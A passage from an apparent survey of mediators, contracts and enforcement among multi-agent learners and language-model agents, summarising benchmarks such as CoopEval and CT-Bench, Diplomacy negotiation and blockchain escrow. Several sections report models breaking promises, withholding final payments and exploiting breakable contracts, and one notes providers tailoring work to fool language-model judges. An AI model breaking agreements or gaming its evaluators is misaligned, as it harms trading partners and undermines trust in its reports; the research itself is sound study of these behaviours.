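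With two agents, delegating a given action is never worse than playing it directly. McAleer and colleagues also prove that any pure-strategy equilibrium in which both agents delegate has at least as high a total reward as every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game. With more agents, staying out can be the better choice. In the three-agent public goods game, if all the agents submit "don't invest" and two of them delegate, the mediator invests for those two, since each then gets 1/3 instead of 0. The third agent gets 4/3 by staying out, just as it did with the naive mediator. The mediator can't discourage this free riding because its rule never gives up any of its members' reward.

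In experiments, McAleer and colleagues compared this rule with a mediator that punishes refusal:

- In random games with two agents and two actions each, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator. It fell further behind as the number of agents or actions grew.
- In a game where agents receive a reward only if they pick each other as partners, the Pareto mediator paired up the delegating agents that had no partner. Its advantage grew with the number of agents, since matching by chance became less likely.
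- In a two-agent version of Cleanup, agents chose at the start whether to delegate for the whole episode. They learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and both the average reward and that of the worse-off agent rose well above the level without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing one.

The Cleanup mediator used a cooperative policy that the researchers had trained beforehand, so the agents only had to learn whether to accept it. The experiment also had just two agents, so it couldn't show free-riding on a coalition.

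The restaurant experiment tested what happens when the mediator's estimates of the agents' preferences are wrong. McAleer and colleagues used Yelp reviews to predict how much each customer would like each of 300 restaurants, which had one to ten places each. When the predictions were correct, the Pareto mediator did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone to a restaurant. The researchers then added private tastes that outweighed the predictions. The planner often sent people to restaurants they disliked, and the Pareto mediator did much better because customers could refuse its help. The guarantee that nobody loses by delegating depends on the mediator's estimates, but the option to refuse limits the damage when they are wrong.

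### Choosing who moves first

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives the mediator much less control. In its games, one agent leads by acting first and the others respond. The mediator decides only who leads at each step.

Leading can be a large advantage. Suppose two agents want to spend the evening together, but agent 1 prefers a film and agent 2 a ballet. Each gets 2 if they both go to its favourite, 1 if they both go to the other's, and 0 if they go to different places. The leader picks its favourite, and the follower does best by joining it. If agent 1 leads for ten evenings, it gets 20 and agent 2 gets 10. If they take turns leading, each gets 15.

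Fixed turns are not always the best solution, however. If leaders can choose between a selfish action and a fairer one, the last leader in a game that ends has no reason to be fair. The leader before it then can't expect a favour in return, so it may act selfishly too, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first step. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi instead train a mediator to maximise a measure of fairness, which in their experiments is the total reward of the worst-off agent. The mediator tracks what each agent has earned so far and can let fair leaders lead again, which gives a selfish agent that wants to lead a reason to leave something for the others.

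The agents and the mediator learn by Q-learning, usually in turns. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that, under certain conditions, they converge to the fairest policies if they know how the environment works. In experiments in several environments, the method produced fairer results than the alternatives. The proofs and experiments assume that followers simply maximise their immediate reward and that everyone knows how they will respond.

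This device is a mediator only in a loose sense. The agents choose all their own actions, but in the model they cannot opt out of the order of moves that the mediator sets. It therefore suits a setting where an authority already controls that order, such as a traffic system that decides who goes first.

### Control instead of payment

Mediators are most useful where agents can't pay one another. Two programs that share a network may have no accounts to pay from, and their owners may have no common way to value a delay. A mediator can still offer them a better outcome. The Pareto mediator's guarantee that no member loses doesn't require comparing one agent's reward with another's. Tennenholtz notes that many settings already have a suitable mediator, such as a broker in a market or a router in a communication network.

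The mediator relies on agents giving up control instead of on payments. The lottery among the ten jobs works only because the agent that loses the draw can't take its job back. Agent 1 in the two-step dilemma accepts the first step only because it can't delegate for the second step alone. The longer agents are unable to withdraw, the more losses the mediator can offset with gains.

As with forced-action contracts, this inability to withdraw is a drawback when circumstances change. An agent that has delegated must wait until the window ends, unless the mediator notices the change and adjusts the plan. McAleer and colleagues suggest letting agents delegate partway through a game as well as at the start, which would give them more autonomy and let them respond to new information. But if agents could also withdraw at any step, each step would again have to be worthwhile on its own, as with a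 window of 1.

Delegating to a mediator also requires more trust than accepting a contract with a known fine. The fine limits what an agent can lose by breaking the contract, whereas a mediator that malfunctions or serves somebody else could choose the worst action available to the agent. Some agents may not be allowed to delegate at all. Tennenholtz says that in the parliament example, no member can hand over the right to vote. A member could at most promise to vote as the mediator's algorithm prescribes, and something else would then have to enforce the promise.

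## Contracts and mediators among language-model agents

Reinforcement learners need long practice with a device before they can use it. In most experiments so far, people wrote the terms and left the agents to negotiate a single number. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar device and act on them straight away. It can also draft its own terms, argue for them and criticize another agent's.

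Contracts and mediators are easier to compare using language-model agents, because a single model can play under both devices with only its instructions changed. A learner trained to sign contracts is a different agent from one trained to delegate to a mediator, so any difference in their results may come from the training rather than the device.

Contract terms written in natural language can be vague or overlook a case, so someone has to interpret them. A persuasive agent may talk its partner into a bad deal, and an agent can break its promises unless something enforces them.

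### Four dilemmas and six models

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in their benchmark, CoopEval. It uses four one-shot games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of the running example with 3 added to each, so mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 1.
- The public goods game is the three-agent version with a multiplier of 1.5. Each agent gets 1.5 if all invest and 1 if none do.
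- In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the agent that named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 4 against 5 brings 6 instead of 5, naming 3 against 4 brings 5 instead of 4, and the same reasoning leads both agents down to 2.
- In the trust game, agent 1 decides whether to invest with agent 2, and agent 2 decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if agent 1 invests and agent 2 shares, and 4 if neither does. If agent 1 invests and agent 2 keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.

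The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers directly. The researchers instructed every model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that the models couldn't recall a famous game by name. In nearly all conditions, every combination of models played each game three times.

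Under repetition, the same agents met again with an 80% chance of another round each time, and they saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version of reputation also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed the terms of a mediator or a contract, then voted for as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A mediator proposal specified one action for each possible number of delegating agents. A contract proposal specified, for each action, a whole-number payment that an agent taking it would receive from the others or pay to them. If a contract won, each agent then decided whether to sign it.

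The agents in CoopEval couldn't talk to each other, and their proposals consisted of numbers and action labels. CoopEval therefore tests whether models can design and understand terms, but not whether they can argue over them.

### Why cooperation is possible but not certain

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these devices can support cooperation in theory. If some combination of actions gives every agent more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, then the game with mediation or contracts has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the agents receive those higher payoffs. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation, provided that agents see the whole history and another round is likely enough. For the shorter histories used in the experiments, they prove only that a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs exists, and it can rest on threats that agents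 would have no reason to carry out.

In the proof for mediation, every agent proposes the same mediator, which cooperates on behalf of all the agents if they all delegate to it and otherwise defects on behalf of those that did. Every agent approves only this mediator, delegates to it if it wins, and defects if another proposal wins. An agent that departs from this plan gets at most the defection payoff. In the proof for contracts, every agent proposes the same contract, which requires every agent to pay a large sum to each other agent that cooperates. This makes cooperation a dominant strategy.

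The theorem doesn't rule out universal defection, which remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under contracts and under the other three devices. If an agent expects the others to reject every contract, its own signature changes nothing, so it may as well reject too and defect.

The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues ruled out such outcomes, but it required a single proposer, which could then claim all the gains. CoopEval's procedure does not guarantee that these outcomes are avoided, but it also does not let a single proposer claim all the gains.

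### How much each device achieved

The researchers rescaled rewards so that 0 is what the agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column of the table shows the average rescaled reward over the four games, and the other columns show the rescaled reward for each game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
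| No device | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a cooperation device, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in games other than the public goods game.

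Models don't defect this consistently in every experiment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) grouped copies of the same model, with no manager or communication, and let each contribute up to 20 tokens. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Results depend on the model version, the game and the wording, so CoopEval's 0.07 is best read as describing how the six models it tested behave in one-shot games when told to maximise their own points.

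Contracts beat mediation overall, but almost all of the difference came from the public goods game. In the other three games the two devices performed almost equally well, and in the trust game repetition did better than both. The ranking would probably change with a different selection of games.

Mediation is particularly difficult in the public goods game, where one agent can free-ride on a coalition of the other two. CoopEval's mediators can't randomise, so a good one must invest only when all three agents delegate. One unreliable model is therefore enough to prevent cooperation, and groups of three are more likely to contain one than pairs are. With six models in every combination, GPT-4o was in about 42% of the groups of three and 31% of the pairs.

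Agents' payoffs can also differ widely when total welfare is high. In the public goods game under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had invested, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Every agent faced the same list of payments, which would have cancelled out if all the agents had chosen the same action, so some must have chosen differently and lost money through the payments. Claude's average varied a lot between repeats, so a few games with large losses may account for most of its shortfall. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

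### Why repetition and reputation did worse

Under repetition and reputation, agents must reward cooperation and punish defection themselves, without transfers or a mediator acting for them. The models did this unevenly. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, when there was no earlier defection to punish.

The way the models responded to each other's records undermined the reputation mechanism. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so agents gained nothing from a good record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Because each retaliation was also recorded as a defection, defection could spread from a few agents through the group.

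Agents cooperated less with the fuller records than without them, although in theory these records help by showing whether a past defection was a justified punishment. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, both versions of reputation tended to work better when agents saw fewer past rounds. The models may have had trouble using long histories.

Whether repetition leads to cooperation also depends on what users ask of their agents. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in practically every round, while its aggressive ones cooperated in only about 26% to 30% of rounds, whatever strategy they faced. A signed contract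 that makes cooperation the dominant strategy would give even an aggressive agent a reason to cooperate, if its owner wants it to maximise its reward.

### Proposals, votes and delegation

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o often proposed mediators that failed to do this.

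Contract proposals made cooperation weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, an agent loses 0.5 for each unit it invests. Any whole-number payment of 1 or more per unit covers that loss, so a good contract is easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payment of exactly 1 only makes an agent indifferent, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium but not weakly dominant. Qwen's proposals in that game achieved only this weaker result.

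The trust game was harder. Agent 2 gives up 10 by sharing with an investor, so the payment must be at least 10 to make sharing as good as keeping the money. Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

The vote made up for some of the bad proposals, since a group needs only one good one. In most games, at least one proposal had unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents then signed the winning contract at an even higher rate. Agreement was rarer for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game.

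GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was dominant but still chose an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Its average score under mediation was 0.24, compared with about 0.86 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. A contract leaves less room for this mistake because, once everyone has signed a good one, an agent only has to recognize that cooperating now has a higher payoff.

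Tewolde and colleagues also tested a version of Stag Hunt in which the reward for hunting together is 5. In this game, however, contracts raised average rewards less than any other device did, from 3.67 without a device to 4.33, while mediation raised them to 4.71. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only 3.53 each under contracts, possibly because the added payments made a simple game harder for them.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that the devices worked as the theory describes. GPT-5.2 classified the reasoning behind each decision, and the most common considerations were the agent's own payoff and what the others would rationally do. The agents rarely appealed to the group's welfare.

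### When better-scoring models spread

The averages above assume that all six models are equally common. In practice, users might drop a model that scores badly. The researchers simulated this with replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows when it scores better than the others and shrinks when it scores worse. They started with equal shares and ran the simulation for 1,000 steps.

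Without a device, average welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the more cooperative models lost ground to those that exploited them. With a device, it rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under both mediation and contracts. (The method needs scores for particular pairings of models, so it couldn't be applied to reputation, where partners keep changing.)

The rise comes from a change in which models play. Under mediation, a model that does not delegate misses the gains from cooperation, so it scores less and becomes rarer. The remaining models then meet reliable partners more often. A model that gains from others' mistakes also scores less once the models that make those mistakes disappear. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen had the second-highest score in the initial population and the second-lowest in the final one.

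A score near 1 therefore means that the surviving models cooperate with one another, not that all six have learned to cooperate. GPT-4o would still score only about 0.25 against the final population under mediation. The simulation also uses a fixed set of six models and averages from three games per combination, and it doesn't test whether someone could build a new agent to exploit the survivors. The change is still encouraging, because selection for selfish success made cooperation more common with these devices and less common without them.

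### A board game with promises and contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models bargain in words and then carry out the agreement over many moves. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a board game in which two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4×4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move uses up a chip of the same colour as the square the player enters. The start and goal corners are green, and the remaining squares are seven red and seven blue. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue chips, and each has two green chips.

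A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. A player that doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so the two can score at most 140 between them. The 80 boards are of three types:

- On 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
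- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay chips for some of each other's later moves, but they can't hand over chips in advance and can refuse to pay when the time comes. The researchers told the models to be selfish. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

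A contract adds binding terms, which the players negotiate in at most eight messages before the first move. Wyse and colleagues tested three forms. One is coded trades, in which the players agree who will pay for which squares. A judge model (Qwen-3-235B) turns their conversation into a structured list, and once both players confirm it, the program makes the payments automatically. A player that can't make a payment it owes scores 0.

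For trades in natural language, the conversation is the contract. Whenever a player wants to move, the judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. In the last form, a share of final points, each player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal. The judge also turns this agreement into a list, and the program makes the transfer at the end.

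Six models played every board, each against a copy of itself. The table gives averages over the six models. The last column shows how often, on asymmetric boards only, both players did better than they could have without any dealings.

| | Share of maximum joint score | Both reach the goal | Both gain (asymmetric boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Coded trades | 89% | 79% | 6% |
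| Trades in natural language | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Shares of final points | 78% | 62% | 10% |

Only coded trades clearly raised the joint score. Sharing points gives a player a reason to help but doesn't move any chips, so the players still have to rely on promises about each move. On some boards, one player controls the squares next to the goal and no longer needs its partner by the time the partner wants to cross them. Sharing points cut the rate of broken promises at this stage from 30% to 21%, which still leaves many players stuck one step from the goal.

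In another version of the game, players could exchange chips immediately instead of promising to pay later. On mutually dependent boards, the models achieved 93% of the maximum without a contract and 95% with shares of points. This suggests that much of the benefit of coded trades in the main version comes from the delay between a promise and its fulfilment.

### Agreements in code and in words

Natural-language trades did worst on the mutually dependent boards. Both players reached the goal in 46% of these games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with coded trades.

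Natural-language contracts and coded trades both covered about 2.6 moves per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needed two, so the pair usually had to arrange further trades during play. Under coded trades, the players proposed 3.0 further trades per game and accepted 1.4. Under natural-language contracts, they proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7. They cited the contract in 94% of their refusals to trade under natural-language contracts, compared with 74% under coded trades. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that didn't cover everything they needed.

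The judge seems to have caused little of the trouble. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, only three were outside the agreement, and in each case it had confused a square with a nearby one. This check covers only approved moves, so it can't show how often the judge refused a move the players had meant the contract to cover.

The two forms differ in more than language. Players making coded trades must confirm a short final list, which gives them a chance to notice what is missing, while players making natural-language trades have only the conversation, which may contain several rejected offers and corrections. A plain-language contract with a clear final text might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

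### When one player doesn't need the other

On asymmetric boards, coded trades raised Blue's average score by 68% compared with no contract. Red's score didn't change significantly, although Red was in the stronger position.

Suppose Blue needs one red chip. Without it Blue scores 0, and with it Blue can score about 70. Red loses 5 points by giving up the chip, so both can gain a lot if Blue gives Red more than 5 points' worth of help in return. But in 49% of coded contracts on these boards, each player agreed to cover the same number of squares for the other. Red gains nothing from an equal swap, because it loses 5 points for every chip it gives and saves at most 5 for every square Blue covers. To gain, Red would have to ask for more squares than it gives and plan a new route across blue squares, and the models seldom did both.

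Agreements to share points make it easier for players to ask for a price. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for its help, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. If both then took shortest routes and Red paid for one of Blue's moves, Red would end up with 83 points instead of the 70 it could get alone, and Blue with 57 instead of 0. These agreements were often very unequal. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive any points. Both players gained on only 10% of these boards, because agreeing on a price didn't ensure that the chips changed hands.

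Bargaining power also depended on information. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the researchers hid each player's chips and best route from the other during the negotiation. Red gained a net 5.1 points from the contract on average, compared with 12.9 when it could see how badly Blue needed help. Part of Red's share may also come from opening every negotiation. When the players negotiated shares of points, Red got about 60% of the points even on boards where its position was no stronger than Blue's.

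### What the two benchmarks can show

CoopEval and CT-Bench use different scales, but their scores can be roughly converted. Two CT-Bench players who made no deals but otherwise played perfectly would together score 140 on an independent board, 70 on an asymmetric one and 0 on a mutually dependent one. Across the 80 boards, this is half the maximum score. If this no-deal score is the baseline, as universal defection is in CoopEval, the models achieved about 0.54 of the possible gain with promises alone and 0.78 with coded trades, which is close to CoopEval's 0.80 for contracts.

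In CoopEval's one-shot games, cooperation almost disappears without a cooperation device. On CT-Bench's boards, however, a player that breaks a promise early may need help later, so even selfish players have some reason to keep their word. Contracts therefore add less where agents already depend on one another over several moves.

CoopEval is better suited to comparing devices because the same models face all of them in the same games, and every model meets every other. Its games are simple enough that the researchers can calculate whether a proposed contract is good, but this means the results can't show whether models could write a contract for a situation they don't fully understand. Each combination was repeated only three times, so averages over many combinations are much more reliable than the score of any one pairing.

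CT-Bench comes closer to real agreements, in which the parties negotiate terms, leave gaps and must keep planning afterwards. But each model bargained with a copy of itself, with the same habits and ideas of fairness, and five of the six played each board only once under each form of contract. A small additional experiment with mixed pairs suggests that self-play misses some of the risk. On mutually dependent boards without a contract, GPT-4.1 as Red averaged 0 against Qwen-3-30B, which honoured none of the 31 promises it was asked to keep. With coded trades, GPT-4.1 scored 54.

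Both benchmarks have enforcement built in, as the simulators for reinforcement learners did, so nobody has to pay for the judge or worry that it favours one side. Most of the models they test are also older than those companies now deploy.

### Mediation and contracts in a marketplace

The devices ranked differently in an experiment with more agents and a longer horizon. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. In a trade, an agent could take the offered goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 saboteurs that always cheated.

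The agents could talk to each other in every condition. With talk alone, the original agents each earned a cumulative 1,209 on average. Mediation raised this to 1,556, but contracts lowered it to 1,130 and a public reputation score lowered it to 1,105.

The agents were slow to use contracts. Each one had to be proposed, reviewed and signed, and a breach carried a penalty of 6. They completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with talk alone. Agents breached 21.3% of the 3,330 contracts that fell due. The saboteurs may account for some of these breaches. The penalty was also the same for trades of any size, so it would have deterred cheating less on large trades.

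Delegating a trade took one action. If both sides delegated, neither could cheat, so an honest agent lost nothing by using the mediator. Agents delegated 57.8% of trades.

This market differs from CoopEval's games in ways that favour informal cooperation. Agents dealt repeatedly with the same seven to nine neighbours, and each could see how often a partner had cheated. Talk alone therefore worked fairly well, and contracts added delay without much more safety. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once with a single model, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But trade dropped sharply under contracts, which shows a drawback that is absent from one-shot games, where an agent loses no other business while it negotiates.

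### Newer models and contracts that nothing enforces

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested more recent models without enforcing the contracts. They had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate supply contracts, mostly for catering, and then carry them out. In some weeks the customer chooses how much to pay, and in others the supplier buys ingredients and delivers dishes. Prices can change, food can spoil and deliveries can go missing. Either side can break the contract, and the only penalty is losing the other's cooperation for the rest of the 11-week game.

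The models agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the agreements left a party worse off than it would have been with no deal. In one of the environments with the most uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. Ordinary language would have let the models include clauses for unexpected problems, such as one allowing the supplier to substitute another dish or make up a shortfall the following week, but none of the contracts had such a clause. When the researchers asked for them, the models added some, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep.

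To study contract performance separately, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that complied as long as the model did. As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A programmed supplier that tried to comply failed in only 2.8% of games, so bad luck explains few of these breaches. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones.

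The gains from cheating were modest. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 6% more as a customer than a program that kept its agreements, and Claude Opus 5 earned about 10% more as a supplier. But each game ended after the 11 weeks, so a customer that withheld the last payment had nothing further to lose. The final payment is a one-shot dilemma within a longer relationship, and these newer models treated it much as CoopEval's models treated their one-shot dilemmas.

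The breach rate depended heavily on the models' instructions. The basic prompt asked them only to maximise their own gain. When the researchers also told them not to break a contract first, or described the prospect of repeated business, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned much less than the program that kept its contracts. Profit-seeking owners may therefore leave such instructions out, and a trading partner usually can't see which instructions an agent has received.

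## What makes an agreement binding

In most of the training experiments, agents could not break an agreement because the simulator applied every transfer to their rewards and carried out every action they had delegated. Agents that deal in real money or act over a real network need another way to enforce their agreements.

### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer needs the agents to have lasting identities, so that none can escape a debt by coming back under a new name. It also needs a record of what each agent did, a way to judge whether those actions met the terms, and control over something the agents value, either their assets or their actions. Each device needs some of these more than others.

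| Device | What the enforcer must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Nothing | Nothing beyond an ordinary transfer |
| Fixed share of reward | Each agent's true reward | Part of that reward |
| Promised payment | Whether the condition was met | The payer's money |
| Formal contract | Who signed and who broke the terms | Assets of every party that might owe a fine |
| Mediator | Who delegated | The delegating agents' actions |

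A gift needs the least enforcement, because once the giver hands it over there is no obligation to break. Sharing a fixed part of one's reward is harder to enforce, because an agent that owes 40% of its reward can gain by misreporting it. A payer can secure a promised payment by setting the money aside in advance. A formal contract requires more, because any party may end up owing a fine, so each party needs assets that the enforcer can take.

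A mediator doesn't have to judge breaches or collect fines, but it must control every action its members could take that matters to the agreement. An agent hasn't really delegated if it hands one account to the mediator and secretly keeps another.

### When the enforcer makes mistakes

Suppose that in the running example a defector pays a fine *f* with probability *p*, and a cooperator pays it by mistake with probability *q*. Defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other agent does, and raises its expected fine from *qf* to *pf*. The fine therefore deters defection only if

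(*p* − *q*)*f* ≥ 1.

| Defectors fined (*p*) | Cooperators fined (*q*) | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 |

A fine of 1.5 works under perfect enforcement and in the second row, but fails in the third. If the enforcer fines cooperators as often as defectors, no fine of any size works.

Who receives the fine also matters. If it goes to the other agent, wrongful fines cancel out on average when both cooperate, and each still expects −1. But the recipient then has a reason to make false accusations, which raises *q*. If the enforcer keeps or destroys the fine, that reason disappears, but each cooperator expects only −1 − *qf*. With the smallest fine that deters defection, cooperating under the contract then beats mutual defection only if *p* is more than twice *q*. An honest enforcer may also charge for its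 work, and the two agents would pay at most 2 in total, because that is their combined gain from the contract.

A larger fine makes up for poor detection only if the agents can pay it. If an agent owns 1, *p* is 80% and *q* is 10%, defecting raises its expected loss by at most 0.7, whatever fine the contract names, so it still comes out 0.3 ahead. If agents also vanish before paying half the time, both probabilities halve and the smallest fine that deters defection doubles to about 2.86. A deposit paid before play solves the problem of vanishing, but it ties up money and excludes agents that don't have it.

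A mediator with imperfect control fails more gradually than a fine that is too small. Suppose an agent can delegate and still defect with probability ε, without the mediator noticing in time. There is no penalty for trying, so both agents try, and each expects −1 − ε. With ε at 10%, that is −1.1, still much better than the −2 from not delegating. A fine slightly below the threshold achieves nothing, because both agents then defect every time.

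### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, nothing enforces an agreement. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, all at the same time, each trying to capture most of its supply centres. A unit can support another player's unit, so players gain by coordinating. They negotiate before each move, but the rules let them break any promise.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned to play without communicating and let them agree on contracts for the coming turn. A peace contract barred two players from moving against each other's territory, while a detailed contract fixed every move of both players' units. The agents simulated how the turn might go under a contract and looked for terms that would benefit both sides.

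At first the contracts were binding because the program set the probability of every forbidden action to zero. Negotiators using detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate, and those using peace contracts won up to 56% more often.

The researchers then made the contracts breakable and added agents that exploited this. The simplest of these ignored its contracts when choosing moves, and it clearly outperformed agents that kept theirs. A more sophisticated one assumed its partner would comply and looked for the best move in response. It won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

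Two kinds of defensive agent kept their own contracts but reacted to a breach for the rest of the game. One kind refused to deal with the offender again, which cut the deviators' advantage sharply but didn't always remove it. The other kind, sanctioning agents, chose moves that maximised their own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did.

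Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents, and it learned to wait until a breach would gain a lot and the others could do little in return. With peace contracts, it honoured 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. With detailed contracts, the figures were 99.7% and 1.0%. When it broke a peace contract, it did so on about turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53% of those games.

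These conditions favour punishment. Everyone sees every move, so *p* is close to 1 and *q* is close to 0, and a player can't leave the game and return under a new identity. But the threat weakens towards the end of the game, just as customers in Sajja and Zimmermann's supply contracts had little to fear from withholding the last payment. Punishment also harms the punisher. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that keep learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves.

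### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow removes the problem of the last payment by taking the money before the work begins. A smart contract can do this automatically. It is a program that holds money and pays it out according to its code, and it runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, drafted a standard for such jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. A job goes through these steps:

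1. The client names an evaluator and a deadline, and the client or the provider sets the price.
2. The client pays the price into escrow.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
4. The evaluator approves the work, which releases the money to the provider, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

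The code prevents a client from simply taking its money back once the provider has submitted the work. Whether the provider gets paid then depends on the evaluator. The standard allows the client to appoint itself as evaluator, reject good work and recover the full price. The client also recovers the full price if an independent evaluator does nothing before the deadline.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes smart contracts as the main way to enforce agreements between software agents, because nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent. In Xu's example, one agent pays another for a computation, and the contract releases the money once it receives cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This suits jobs whose results a program can check. For most other jobs, the contract relies on a report about the world and transfers the money even if the report is false. In the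 running example, two deposits of 1.5 would be enough to secure cooperation, but only if the contract received a correct report of which agent had defected.

One safeguard is to make evaluators post a stake that they lose if they judge dishonestly. A contributor to the online discussion of *ERC-8183* notes that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. If the system catches a corrupt evaluator one time in four, for example, the stake must be more than four times the bribe. The contributor also favours assigning evaluators partly at random, so that a client can't pick a friendly one. Somebody still has to decide whether an evaluator judged dishonestly. In April 2026, a developer reported in the same discussion that an evaluator with a stake was running on a test network and had rejected the work in its first live evaluation.

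### Language models as judges

A language model can judge work that no formula can assess, as one did with conversations in CT-Bench. In a test described in the *ERC-8183* discussion, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek each examined a piece of work. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient. The system rejected the work because two-thirds approval was below its threshold.

A strict threshold like this protects clients from paying for bad work, but it also leaves more good work unpaid. Suppose each of three models approves good work 90% of the time and bad work 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If all three must approve, about 73% of good work and 0.1% of bad work passes. If two approvals are enough, about 97% of good work and 3% of bad work passes. By the same reasoning as with fines, if a provider saves 1 by doing bad work, the payment must be at least 1.37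 under unanimity to make good work worthwhile, but only 1.06 under majority rule.

The assumption that the judges are independent is optimistic, because models often learn from similar data and a provider can present its work in a way that appeals to all of them. A panel may therefore add less protection than the same number of independent judges would, especially against a provider that has studied the judges.

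### Secure hardware

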